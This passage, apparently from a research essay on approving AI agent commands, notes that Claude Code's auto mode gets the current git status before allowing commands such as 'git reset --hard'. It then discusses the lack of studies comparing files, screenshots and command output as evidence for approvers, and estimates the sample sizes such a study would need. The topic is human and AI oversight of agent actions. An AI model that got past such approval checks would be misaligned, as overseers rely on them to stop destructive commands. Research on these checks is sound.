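Attachments also help AI approvers. Claude Code's auto mode now receives the current `git status` before deciding whether to allow a command such as `git reset --hard`, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent to attach it.

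None of these studies compared files, screenshots and command output. HANSEL comes closest because it concerns the form of the evidence, but its participants checked finished web tasks instead of approving commands. The advice to use text for exact values and images for charts therefore rests on reasoning about what each format can show, not on measured error rates.

A direct comparison would give people the same requests and the same facts, and vary only whether the facts came as a file, a screenshot or command output. To reliably detect a difference like the one between the log and the ledger (32.5% against 24.2%), the study would need about 460 harmful requests for each format, nearly four times as many as Hossain and colleagues had for each interface. If each person saw only one harmful request, to keep such requests rare, it would need about 1,380 people, slightly more than Anthropic's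 vendor recruited.
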